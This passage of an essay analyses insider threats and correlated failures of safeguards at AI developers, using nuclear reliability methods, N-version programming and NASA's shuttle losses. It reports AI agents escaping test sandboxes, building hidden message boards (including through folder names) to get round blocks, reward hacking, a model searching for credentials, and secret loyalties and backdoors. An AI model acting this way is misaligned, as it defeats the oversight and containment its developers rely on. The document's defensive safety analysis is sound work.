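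A secret loyalty would be harder to find than a backdoor, because the model would work towards one person's goals in many situations without waiting for a trigger. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially once AI systems have replaced the employees who might object. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, so the danger lies mostly in the future.

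### Separation of duties and two-person approval

The standard remedy is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive action so that no one can complete it alone. An insider then has to deceive or recruit someone else. The simplest form is two-person approval. For example, one person might propose a change to the training data and another approve it, while a log that neither can edit records both steps. Aviation rules similarly require a second inspector for some maintenance work.

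Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to authorize any change to a dataset and the release of any new model. They would keep datasets in write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite. They also want an independent check that the model being deployed is the one people approved, using hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes.

Hashes help much less during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. A full record of every step would probably take too much storage. So the check on the weights is weakest at the stage where the post-training employee works. Published guidance also covers tampering less thoroughly than theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that RAND, a research institute, has mapped the threats and defences for theft of model weights, but that no equivalent framework exists for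 secret changes to a model.

Developers have begun to narrow permissions. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, but it gave no figures.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it updated in October 2026, Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical development work. By January 2027, it wants AI to search these records for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI models. It has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who swapped in an altered model, but it would not detect a backdoor that had already passed through approved training. Central records also concentrate permissions in a new place, since anyone who can edit them could hide tampering with either safeguard.

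Two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person checks the request. A colleague who has worked beside the requester for years may approve it in seconds. Two approvers who report to the same director may both know which answer she wants, and if she is the insider, she can pressure both. Davidson and colleagues therefore want information security that holds even against senior executives. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many protections, although some, such as government oversight, are outside one leader's control.

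### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged two cases in which a change to its chatbot Grok bypassed approval. Both changes were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources which said that Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change.

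At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorized, violated its policies and bypassed its code review. The company promised to add checks on employees' changes, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish the prompts.

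According to xAI, the change bypassed review, so no reviewer had a chance to catch the problem. Requiring a second person's approval does little if the system lets one person make a change alone. After February, xAI had reason to know this could happen, but it was still possible three months later.

The evidence comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual, and it concerns Grok's instructions rather than its trained values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the May change within days. A behavior trained into a model's weights would be harder to find and remove. xAI also did not report that anyone had opened access to data at the same time, so the case illustrates a failed approval process rather than a failure of both safeguards.

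Publishing the prompts lets people who don't report to anyone at xAI review them, but these reviewers see a change only after someone has made it. A developer could hardly publish its private training data or a list of who can access its servers.

### How much a second check is worth

Nuclear engineers have tried to put numbers on checks that are not independent. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, is a method from 1983 for estimating how often people at nuclear plants make mistakes. It defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. If a second check would fail with probability p on its own, THERP gives these conditional failure probabilities:

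| Dependence | Formula | Result when p = 1% | Both checks fail, if the first also fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | about 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | about 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the five formulas into one, which amounts to a + (1 − a)p. The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. We can think of a as the share of cases in which the second checker goes along with the first. In the remaining cases, she checks properly and fails with probability p.

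More careful checking therefore helps little if people still go along with one another. At moderate dependence, lowering p from 1% to 0.1% reduces the conditional failure probability only from 15.1% to 14.4%. Keeping p at 1% but lowering dependence from moderate to low reduces it from 15.1% to about 6%.

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes a simpler method that uses THERP's levels. Analysts look at whether the same person or crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place and whether new cues appear in between. At an AI developer, dependence would probably be high if two members of one team approved a request within minutes of each other, in the same chat thread, after both reading the requester's summary.

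Whaley and Kelly trace dependence between errors to a false belief about the situation that persists from one action to the next. Such a belief makes the next error more likely, whereas a slip such as a typing error does not. They consider dependence likely when a second checker knows and trusts the operator and does not use a form.

Each additional checker helps less than the one before. When people check an operator's work over his shoulder, THERP normally assigns at least moderate dependence to the second checker and at least high dependence to the third. By its formula, a third checker who would miss 1% of errors when working independently will miss at least half of the errors that got past everyone else.

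New information can break the dependence. In Whaley and Kelly's example, a reactor crew fails to recognize a loss of coolant. Pumps then begin to malfunction and alarms go off, so Whaley and Kelly treat the crew's next chance to respond as independent, even though the crew hasn't changed. An approver at an AI developer could likewise look at the altered training data, or at a list of what an account can access, instead of relying on the requester's description.

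### Why the nuclear numbers don't transfer

THERP's numbers are uncertain even for nuclear plants. According to Yang and Park, its creators chose the values of *a* without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight example pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on one or two participants, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions.

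The estimates also assume that, without dependence, a student would fail the second action only 0.1% of the time. Students failed some of these actions in a quarter or a third of trials, so some of the estimated dependence may be ordinary difficulty. For one pair, replacing the assumed 0.1% with the second action's overall failure rate of 33% lowers the estimated dependence from 53% to 30%. That may be too low, because the overall rate already includes any failures that dependence caused.

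THERP was also designed for small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. Whaley and Kelly expect dependence between larger tasks to be the exception, unless one false belief affects both tasks. Approving a training run or reorganizing permissions seems closer to a larger task, which would favour lower estimates of dependence. But Whaley and Kelly also warn that an organization's culture can link different crews over long periods, so using a different approver on a different day does not guarantee independence.

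They also caution against counting the same influence twice. If analysts have already raised both failure rates because staff are under stress, they should not also add dependence for that stress. The strained state in the invented developer's table already includes that effect, so THERP's dependence levels could account only for any link that remains between the two failures within a given state.

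The largest difference is that THERP describes operators who are trying to do their jobs, while an insider can deliberately raise the dependence by choosing a trusting approver, asking when she is busy and writing a misleading summary. The formulas are more useful for comparing arrangements, such as an approver from the requester's own team and one from another department, than for predicting how often an insider would succeed.

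An AI developer would need its own data to do better, and ordinary reviews may not provide it. Anthropic ran an extra check on whether a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards matched the document describing the values it wants its models to have. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The remaining data may have been sound, or both reviews may have missed the same faults. A developer could tell which is true by planting known faults and counting how many each review missed and how many both missed.

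### The case for overlap

Some overlap is useful because few people know both how to train a large model and how to protect the systems it runs on, and a small developer may not have two qualified people for every approval. An outsider who doesn't understand the training data is independent of the requester but might approve almost anything. By THERP's formula, an expert who would miss 1% of problems when working independently misses about half of them when her judgment is highly dependent on the requester's, but she is still a better second check than an independent approver who misses 60%.

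Security staff also need to understand training to defend it. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned data leaves no altered line of code for ordinary security tools to flag. When Anthropic built a monitor to stop models from escaping their test environments, it had to modify the version for training environments so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it. A security engineer who knew nothing about reinforcement learning might not have seen the need for that change.

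But people can share knowledge without sharing permissions. A security engineer can read training data without being able to change it. A researcher who joins the security team in a crisis can give up her old permissions until she goes back, when her new ones expire. Davidson and colleagues likewise want employees and auditors to have access to AI systems that are skilled at AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect.

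Knowledge of a safeguard carries some risk even without permissions. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep how their data filters work confidential, because an attacker who understands a filter can write poisoned data that passes it. A security engineer who studies the filters to improve them also learns how to defeat them. If she has no permission to add training data, she still needs a colleague's help or a way to place poisoned data in the public sources that the developer collects.

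## Can separate teams still miss the same danger?

Two teams can share no staff, managers or passwords and still overlook the same danger. The danger may be hard for anyone to see, or both teams may share a false belief. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system acts on the majority's answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

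Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

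Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all of them. Two independent programs with the same failure rates would probably not have failed on any of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

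Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other programs.

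### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the task was too small. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. They concluded that a stricter process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson found.

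Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a test of independence must examine whether programs fail on the same input, not count identical faults. Quite different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA study, and noted that its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

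The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor guide to industry, although the critics' own studies used students too. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they had set. Separate versions still helped in their experiment. A majority vote among three programs failed on average 0.004% of the time, making it nearly twenty times as reliable as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 600 times as reliable. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, these are averages, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

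More testing may not find faults that programs share. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, a training team and a security team could each test their own safeguard thoroughly and still leave the same gap.

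### Why separate work is not independent work

People who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) prove in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written programs fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally hard.

Suppose that half of the dangers an AI developer faces arise while a model is being tested and half after its release. The training team and the security team each miss 30% of the dangers in testing and 10% of those after release. They both miss the same danger in 9% of cases in testing and 1% after release, or 5% overall. Each team misses 20% of all dangers, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same danger in 4% of cases.

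If two teams have the same strengths and weaknesses, the chance that the second misses a danger that the first has missed is

P(second misses | first misses) = p + V/p.

Here p is the average miss rate, and V, the variance, measures how much the miss rate differs between kinds of danger. In the example, p is 0.2 and V is 0.01, so the chance rises from 20% to 25%.

The dependence can be much greater when mistakes are rare and concentrated in a few situations. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every version of a program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and failures occur only in the remaining 1%. A single version fails 0.58% of the time, and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only 0.003% of the time. Two careful teams could have the same problem if their few mistakes involve the same unusual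 danger.

### Teams with different weaknesses

Teams that use different methods may find different dangers hard to catch, as Littlewood and Miller allow for in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose the training team still misses 30% of dangers in testing and 10% after release, but the security team misses 10% in testing and 30% after release.

| | Training and security teams miss, in testing | Training and security teams miss, after release | Each team's average | Both miss |
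|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 30% and 30% | 10% and 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 30% and 10% | 10% and 30% | 20% | 3% |

Neither team has improved, but the share of dangers that both miss is now below the 4% predicted by independence. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same can happen in redundant hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

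Opposite weaknesses are hard to arrange. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between different methods in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, which they call contrived. They also warn that a different method may be worse. If the security team had the opposite weaknesses but missed dangers twice as often, at 20% in testing and 60% after release, 6% of dangers would get past both teams, which is more than with two similar teams.

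The benefit also depends on either team being able to stop a danger alone. Littlewood and colleagues show that using different methods can sometimes make failure more likely when a majority of three decides the outcome.

A developer would struggle to prove that its teams are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must go through about 46,000 realistic trials without a failure before we can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. If a developer multiplied two 1% failure rates to claim a joint rate of one in 10,000, it would need roughly 46,000 realistic attacks to check the claim.

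### Assumptions that AI developers' teams may share

Some dangers are hard for both teams to notice because both have assumed those dangers don't exist. The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents document parts of the first, second and fourth assumptions below, but they describe what the companies did more than what their staff believed.

| Assumption | What the companies document | What we have to infer |
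|---|---|---|
| Tests are less dangerous than deployment | Both companies ran hacking tests with fewer protections than their released models have. Anthropic says its security work in the spring missed evaluations. | That both teams thought tests were safer |
| Agents in separate runs do not cooperate | OpenAI calls the coordination between its agents unexpected. | That the training team and the security team both failed to expect it |
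| Senior staff are not a threat | The incidents did not involve senior staff, so they provide no evidence. | The whole assumption |
| Another team's safeguard will catch the rest | Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence in the tests. | That either team did less because it trusted the other |

The first assumption is plausible because a model under test has no customers and is supposed to be in a closed environment. But Anthropic now says hacking tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the incidents. These tests push models to persist and to look for ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. OpenAI removed protections to measure what its models could do, so its decision doesn't show that anyone believed tests were safe.

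OpenAI's network provides better evidence for the second assumption. Many of its research runs used the same password for the package service, which let agents read one another's notes and build the first message board without exploiting a flaw. A security team that expected separate runs to cooperate would have had a strong reason to give each its own password and storage. The training team had taught models to work together, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the team expected them to seek out agents working on unrelated tasks.

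This blind spot may explain why the network allowed the message board, but it can't explain the delays that followed, because at least some people at OpenAI knew from late May that agents could communicate across runs.

If both teams assumed that senior staff were not a threat and so did not check changes a director requested, both safeguards would be weaker. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, which is a reason to worry about this but not evidence of what OpenAI's or Anthropic's teams believe.

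If each team relies on the other to catch dangers, both can miss the same danger more often, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Suppose each team lets its own miss rate rise to 10% because it thinks the other misses only 1%. Each expects both teams to miss the same danger in 1 of 1,000 cases, but they do so in 1 of 100.

### How one assumption reaches both teams

Separate teams can miss the same danger if they are hired from the same pool. Knight and Leveson's students worked at universities 3,000 miles apart, but they had learned similar mathematics and misunderstood some of the same parts of it. An AI developer that recruits both teams from the same few university departments and rival companies may hire people who worry about the same attacks. This is an inference, since neither company, in describing its incidents, said where its staff had trained. The experiment also suggests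 that recruiting more widely would help only to a point, because some problems are hard even for people with quite different backgrounds.

A shared threat model can more directly cause both teams to miss the same danger. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and how they might do it. If it omits a kind of attacker, both teams can do excellent work and still leave the same gap, much as separate programmers will all reproduce an error in their specification. OpenAI says that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor when people assess them separately.

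Two teams with their own versions of the document can still miss the same danger if one person wrote both versions. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications in three different languages, all by the same author, and they call the independence "syntactic only". In a better arrangement they describe, researchers compared two independently written specifications and repaired the faults before the next stage of development. Similarly, a training team and a security team could each write a threat model before seeing the other's, then compare the two and repair the faults.

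Outside advisers can notice dangers that a team has missed, but if both teams rely on the same adviser, they may miss the same danger. METR studied the agents' behaviour in OpenAI's incident and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's. If it overlooked a danger, it could wrongly reassure both companies. There is no evidence that this has happened, and outside news has already exposed one gap at Anthropic, which OpenAI's disclosure convinced that it needed to strengthen the sandboxes themselves.

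### One AI model reviewing both safeguards

AI developers can now also spread a blind spot by using their own models as reviewers. Anthropic runs automated reviews of training environments, before and during training, and of changes to infrastructure code. Since developing Claude Mythos Preview, it has also used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. OpenAI used its models to search for flaws in critical infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack, and it recommends that organizations continually use AI agents to try to break their own defences.

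Neither company says that one model does all of these jobs. But a developer has good reasons to use its best model for each, since the model is already available and no confidential code has to leave the company. If the developer does this, the training and security teams may rely on the same reviewer without ever speaking to each other.

After OpenAI blocked the first message board, agents created a second by writing messages in the names of folders on the package service. Suppose that a developer's model doesn't recognize folder names as a way to communicate. It would approve the service's code, overlook training tasks in which agents earn reward by leaving such messages, and never try the method when testing containment. The developer would then have three clean reports, none of which mentions this way of communicating.

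The extra reviews might add little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model never recognizes 8% of dangers, whatever its job, and that each review misses a random 2% of the rest. One review then misses 9.8% of all dangers. Three independent reviews with that miss rate would together miss only about 0.1%, but three reviews by this model still miss about 8%. Different instructions for each job help only if they make the model notice dangers it would otherwise overlook.

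Yang's test of gates for AI agents, described earlier, gives some idea of how often real models miss the same things. When one language-model judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, whereas a judge missed only about 9% of the actions that the fixed rules had missed. Some of the judges' shared misses came from difficult cases, so replacing one judge with a different model might not remove them all. The judges ruled only on single proposed actions, so the figures could be quite different for models that review code or training environments.

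Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have again begun to produce many versions from one specification. If one model writes every version, the versions may share misunderstandings, as the students' did, with even less variety in the training and experience behind them.

Rewording a request and asking the same model again may help somewhat. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar experiment with Knight and Leveson's programs. When a program failed, researchers reran it with slightly altered input. The chance that it failed again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Rewording might similarly get a language model past a chance mistake, but it is unlikely to supply an idea the model lacks.

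A shared blind spot can be harmless in one job, searching a sandbox for weaknesses before a test. Anthropic advises its partners to have the model they are about to test do this search itself, under close supervision and without internet access. If the model misses a hole when asked to look for one, it may also miss it during the test.

However, the model will have many more chances during the test. If it finds a particular hole in one attempt out of a thousand, it would miss that hole in a hundred practice attempts about 90% of the time, but would almost certainly find it in ten thousand test runs. Anthropic therefore recommends lengthy practice before tests that involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, only one of them has to find the hole. A stronger model or a human attacker might also find a hole that the first model missed, so passing this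 check is weak evidence that the sandbox would hold anyone else.

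## How does an organization come to accept warning signs about both safeguards?

People can also see a danger and carry on. OpenAI staff noticed agents using a forbidden message board in late May and again on June 27, and the agents kept using it after both discoveries. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) revisits her study of how NASA came to accept a known danger before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. She called the process normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

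### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the gap. For years, engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after flights. A presidential commission portrayed managers as having knowingly taken a chance and broken NASA's rules to launch on time.

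Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct. But when she examined three of the most controversial rule violations, she found that the managers had followed the rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found the same sequence again and again:

1. After a flight, engineers found damage to the O-rings and reported it as a possible danger.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint would still hold.
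3. Engineers and managers formally accepted the risk.
4. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.
5. The accepted damage became a precedent, and engineers judged the next damage against it.

An organization can come to accept serious warning signs if it compares each new problem with those it has already accepted instead of with its original standard. The space shuttle's boosters were designed to allow no erosion of the O-rings, but after a few flights the engineers were comparing new erosion with old erosion. Suppose an AI developer similarly accepts a training run if the model cheats at most a tenth more often than in the last run it accepted. If the model cheats on 2% of tasks at first, the accepted rate can pass 5% after ten more runs and 13% after twenty, even though nobody approved more than a small rise at a time.

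NASA did all this openly. In 1985, after severe O-ring damage on one flight, managers placed a launch constraint on the boosters, the official status for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. The booster manager then waived the constraint before every remaining flight in the year before Challenger, without fixing the seals. A waiver at NASA was a signed document that granted an exception after an extra review, although the commission thought he had ignored a rule.

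Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers had analysed the damage and sincerely believed it was safe to fly. But by her account, the safe landings helped convince them, and a safe landing is weak evidence about a seal that fails only occasionally.

Vaughan also explains why nobody outside the booster team stepped in. Some damage followed unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Sometimes several flights came back undamaged after engineers made a fix, which suggested that the problem had gone away. Once damage became frequent, people saw it as routine. Each higher level of review also received less information. The lowest level held day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, which were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because the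 organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though nobody was concealing it.

When a system has two safeguards, a working backup can make the first one's failure look harmless. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* mentions that on the earlier flights, the joint's second O-ring stopped the gas from escaping when the first seal failed.

Each of an AI developer's two safeguards, trained values and access controls, could make the other's failures seem harmless. If a model tries to escape and containment stops it, the training team can treat the attempt as a curiosity. The security team can likewise treat an open internet connection as a minor lapse if the model happens to ignore it. Either way, only one safeguard worked, and the lack of damage makes it easier for the developer to keep relying on just one.

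### The same pattern before Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements prohibited foam loss, but managers came to treat it as a maintenance issue between flights. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes the board's conclusion that with each safe landing, NASA's staff increasingly saw foam loss as inevitable, and as either unlikely to endanger the shuttle or an acceptable risk.

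In *System Effects*, her later comparison of the two accidents, Vaughan points out that many parts of the shuttle failed to perform as expected on every mission. Since anomalies were normal, neither eroded seals nor loose foam stood out as a warning. Warnings are similarly hard to spot when training a large AI model, because millions of attempts at tasks will include many oddities, only a few of which matter.

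The board's findings are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the accidents.

### Telling normalization from an ordinary mistake

A case is normalization of deviance only if people knew of a standard, their work repeatedly departed from it without visible harm, and they came to treat the departures as acceptable, either on record or by habit. These conditions are needed because almost any missed warning can look like a bad habit in hindsight.

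The test excludes a recent lapse at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. People cannot come to accept a departure they don't know about, so this was an oversight.

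Three other cases come closer.

| Case | Known standard | Repeated departures | No visible harm | Treated as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's O-rings | Design allowed no erosion | Over years of flights | Every shuttle landed until Challenger | Yes, in signed waivers |
| OpenAI's June 27 decision | Internet access forbidden in many runs | Staff saw violations in late May and June | No damage that staff are known to have seen | Staff advised against stopping, for unpublished reasons |
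| Reward hacking at OpenAI | Models should do tasks as intended, but the line is blurred | Yes, and more often as training went on | Little before July | OpenAI calls it common but says it fixes most cases |
| Anthropic's dismissed flags | Flawed environments should leave training | "In some cases", without a count | Unclear | Reviewers labelled real faults as false alarms |

### OpenAI's June 27 decision

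The June 27 decision meets most of the test. OpenAI describes the internet access that a team saw in late May as disallowed, so a standard existed. The responders who let the run continue knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the package service to get into other parts of the network.

But a single error of judgement would have looked the same from outside. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so a responder might have expected them to scan a network and taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working. That would still have been a mistake, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own systems, but it could have happened without any history of accepted violations.

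To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether the on-call staff had heard about the late-May sighting, whether they had given similar advice about other runs, and whether any written rule told them when to stop a test. But OpenAI's technical report covers the alarm and the decision in three sentences. Even Vaughan, who had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, misread her own case for over a year.

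Structural secrecy is easier to support, because the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board on July 5. They could have missed it without anyone hiding it, if a summary they received described a compromised server but left out the notes that agents were passing through it.

### Reward hacking as a common problem

OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations" and says that all current leading language models do it. This resembles the way frequent O-ring damage became routine. But a company can consider a problem common without accepting it, as hospitals do with infections, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

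The standard is also less clear than NASA's. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so an engineer who lets a doubtful one pass may not be breaking any rule.

OpenAI discovered only after the attack that cheating had increased during the training runs for the research model. Nobody had measured the increase, so staff could not have knowingly accepted it, just as Anthropic's staff could not have knowingly accepted the gap in their classifiers. OpenAI's staff may not have looked for the increase earlier because they were used to reward hacking, but OpenAI has published nothing to confirm this.

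### Anthropic's dismissed flags and recorded flaws

The behavior of Anthropic's reviewers is closer to a habit, since they repeatedly ruled on flagged training environments and wrongly dismissed some of the flags. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and trying to make its automated checks more precise. The effort to improve precision suggests that many flags were false. If nine in ten flags are false, a reviewer who expects the next one to be false is usually right, and she will tend to look less closely at the one that is real.

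Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or whether the share they dismissed grew over time. If it grew while the quality of the flags stayed the same, that would point to normalization; if it held steady, ordinary human error would be the more likely explanation.

The company's leaders discarded some training in February and froze changes to the environments in April. NASA's managers had a comparable tool, the launch constraint, but they waived it.

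Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' abilities and test results, may be a better place to look. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier cards described milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning in the 2026 incidents. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

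Recording a flaw and carrying on partly resembles a NASA waiver. Anthropic also says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known flaws can be, so it had underestimated them. But a system card doesn't show that anyone lowered a standard to let a model through. Anthropic found that biased reasoning generally became less common across its released models, whereas NASA accepted more and more erosion.

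### How one safety culture reaches both teams

Safety culture is the set of habits and expectations that determine how seriously an organization's members take safety. The term became popular after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A training team and a security team may have different skills and never meet, but they work for the same leaders and notice what happens to people who raise alarms.

When leaders respond to one team's warning, the other team learns what to expect. After Anthropic threw away three days of training, a security engineer could infer that leaders might also accept an expensive delay over her own warning. At NASA, by contrast, anyone who wanted a redesign had to show that the shuttle was unsafe to fly, because a redesign took money and time, the boosters' chief engineer told Vaughan. Nobody had to show that it was safe. If an AI developer's leaders put the burden of proof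 on whoever raises a concern, they will hear less about strange behaviour in models and strange traffic on the network.

People also need to know that they may stop the work. A NASA engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he wasn't of the right grade. OpenAI now lets the staff who receive its most serious alerts end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have had to justify continuing. Because the rule covers several teams, it could make pausing a shared habit as easily as the old practice could spread a bad one. But it will fail if staff mistake a real alert for a false one, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

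An organization can also overlook warning signs that don't disrupt its work. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings. When a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas an eroded O-ring cost very little. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the package service, but not on June 27, when the service was still running. A model that cheats in training or quietly reads another system's files may not interrupt anyone's work, so a company that reacts mainly to disruption can miss early failures of both safeguards.

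We have the least public information about whether the two companies reward staff who report bad news. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff could not act as a check because they stayed silent. To find out whether safety staff at an AI developer also stay silent, we would want to know how often they object, how often leaders accept their objections, and what happens to their careers afterward. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this information in its accounts of the incidents. Both have published embarrassing findings about themselves, which is a good sign, but they published the most embarrassing ones after outsiders had already suffered the damage.

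### Does a better safety culture score predict fewer accidents?

Researchers usually measure safety culture by surveying staff, asking, for example, whether managers put safety ahead of production. They often call the result safety climate, meaning the perceptions staff share at the time of the survey.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, compared safety culture survey answers from 2,876 employees at 63 nuclear sites with safety records at those sites. Sites with better survey scores tended to have better safety records at about the same time, but the evidence that the scores predicted later performance was weaker.

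This comparison has a sample size of only 63, because each site has one safety record however many of its employees answer the survey. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. If 63 sites show a correlation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.47. Even a survey of nearly the whole US industry therefore cannot measure a modest effect precisely.

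*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2009), which combined 90 studies from many kinds of work, also found that groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was roughly −0.4 after correction for measurement error, which accounts for about 16% of the variation between groups. The relationship was much weaker for individuals' own perceptions of the safety climate than for perceptions shared by a group.

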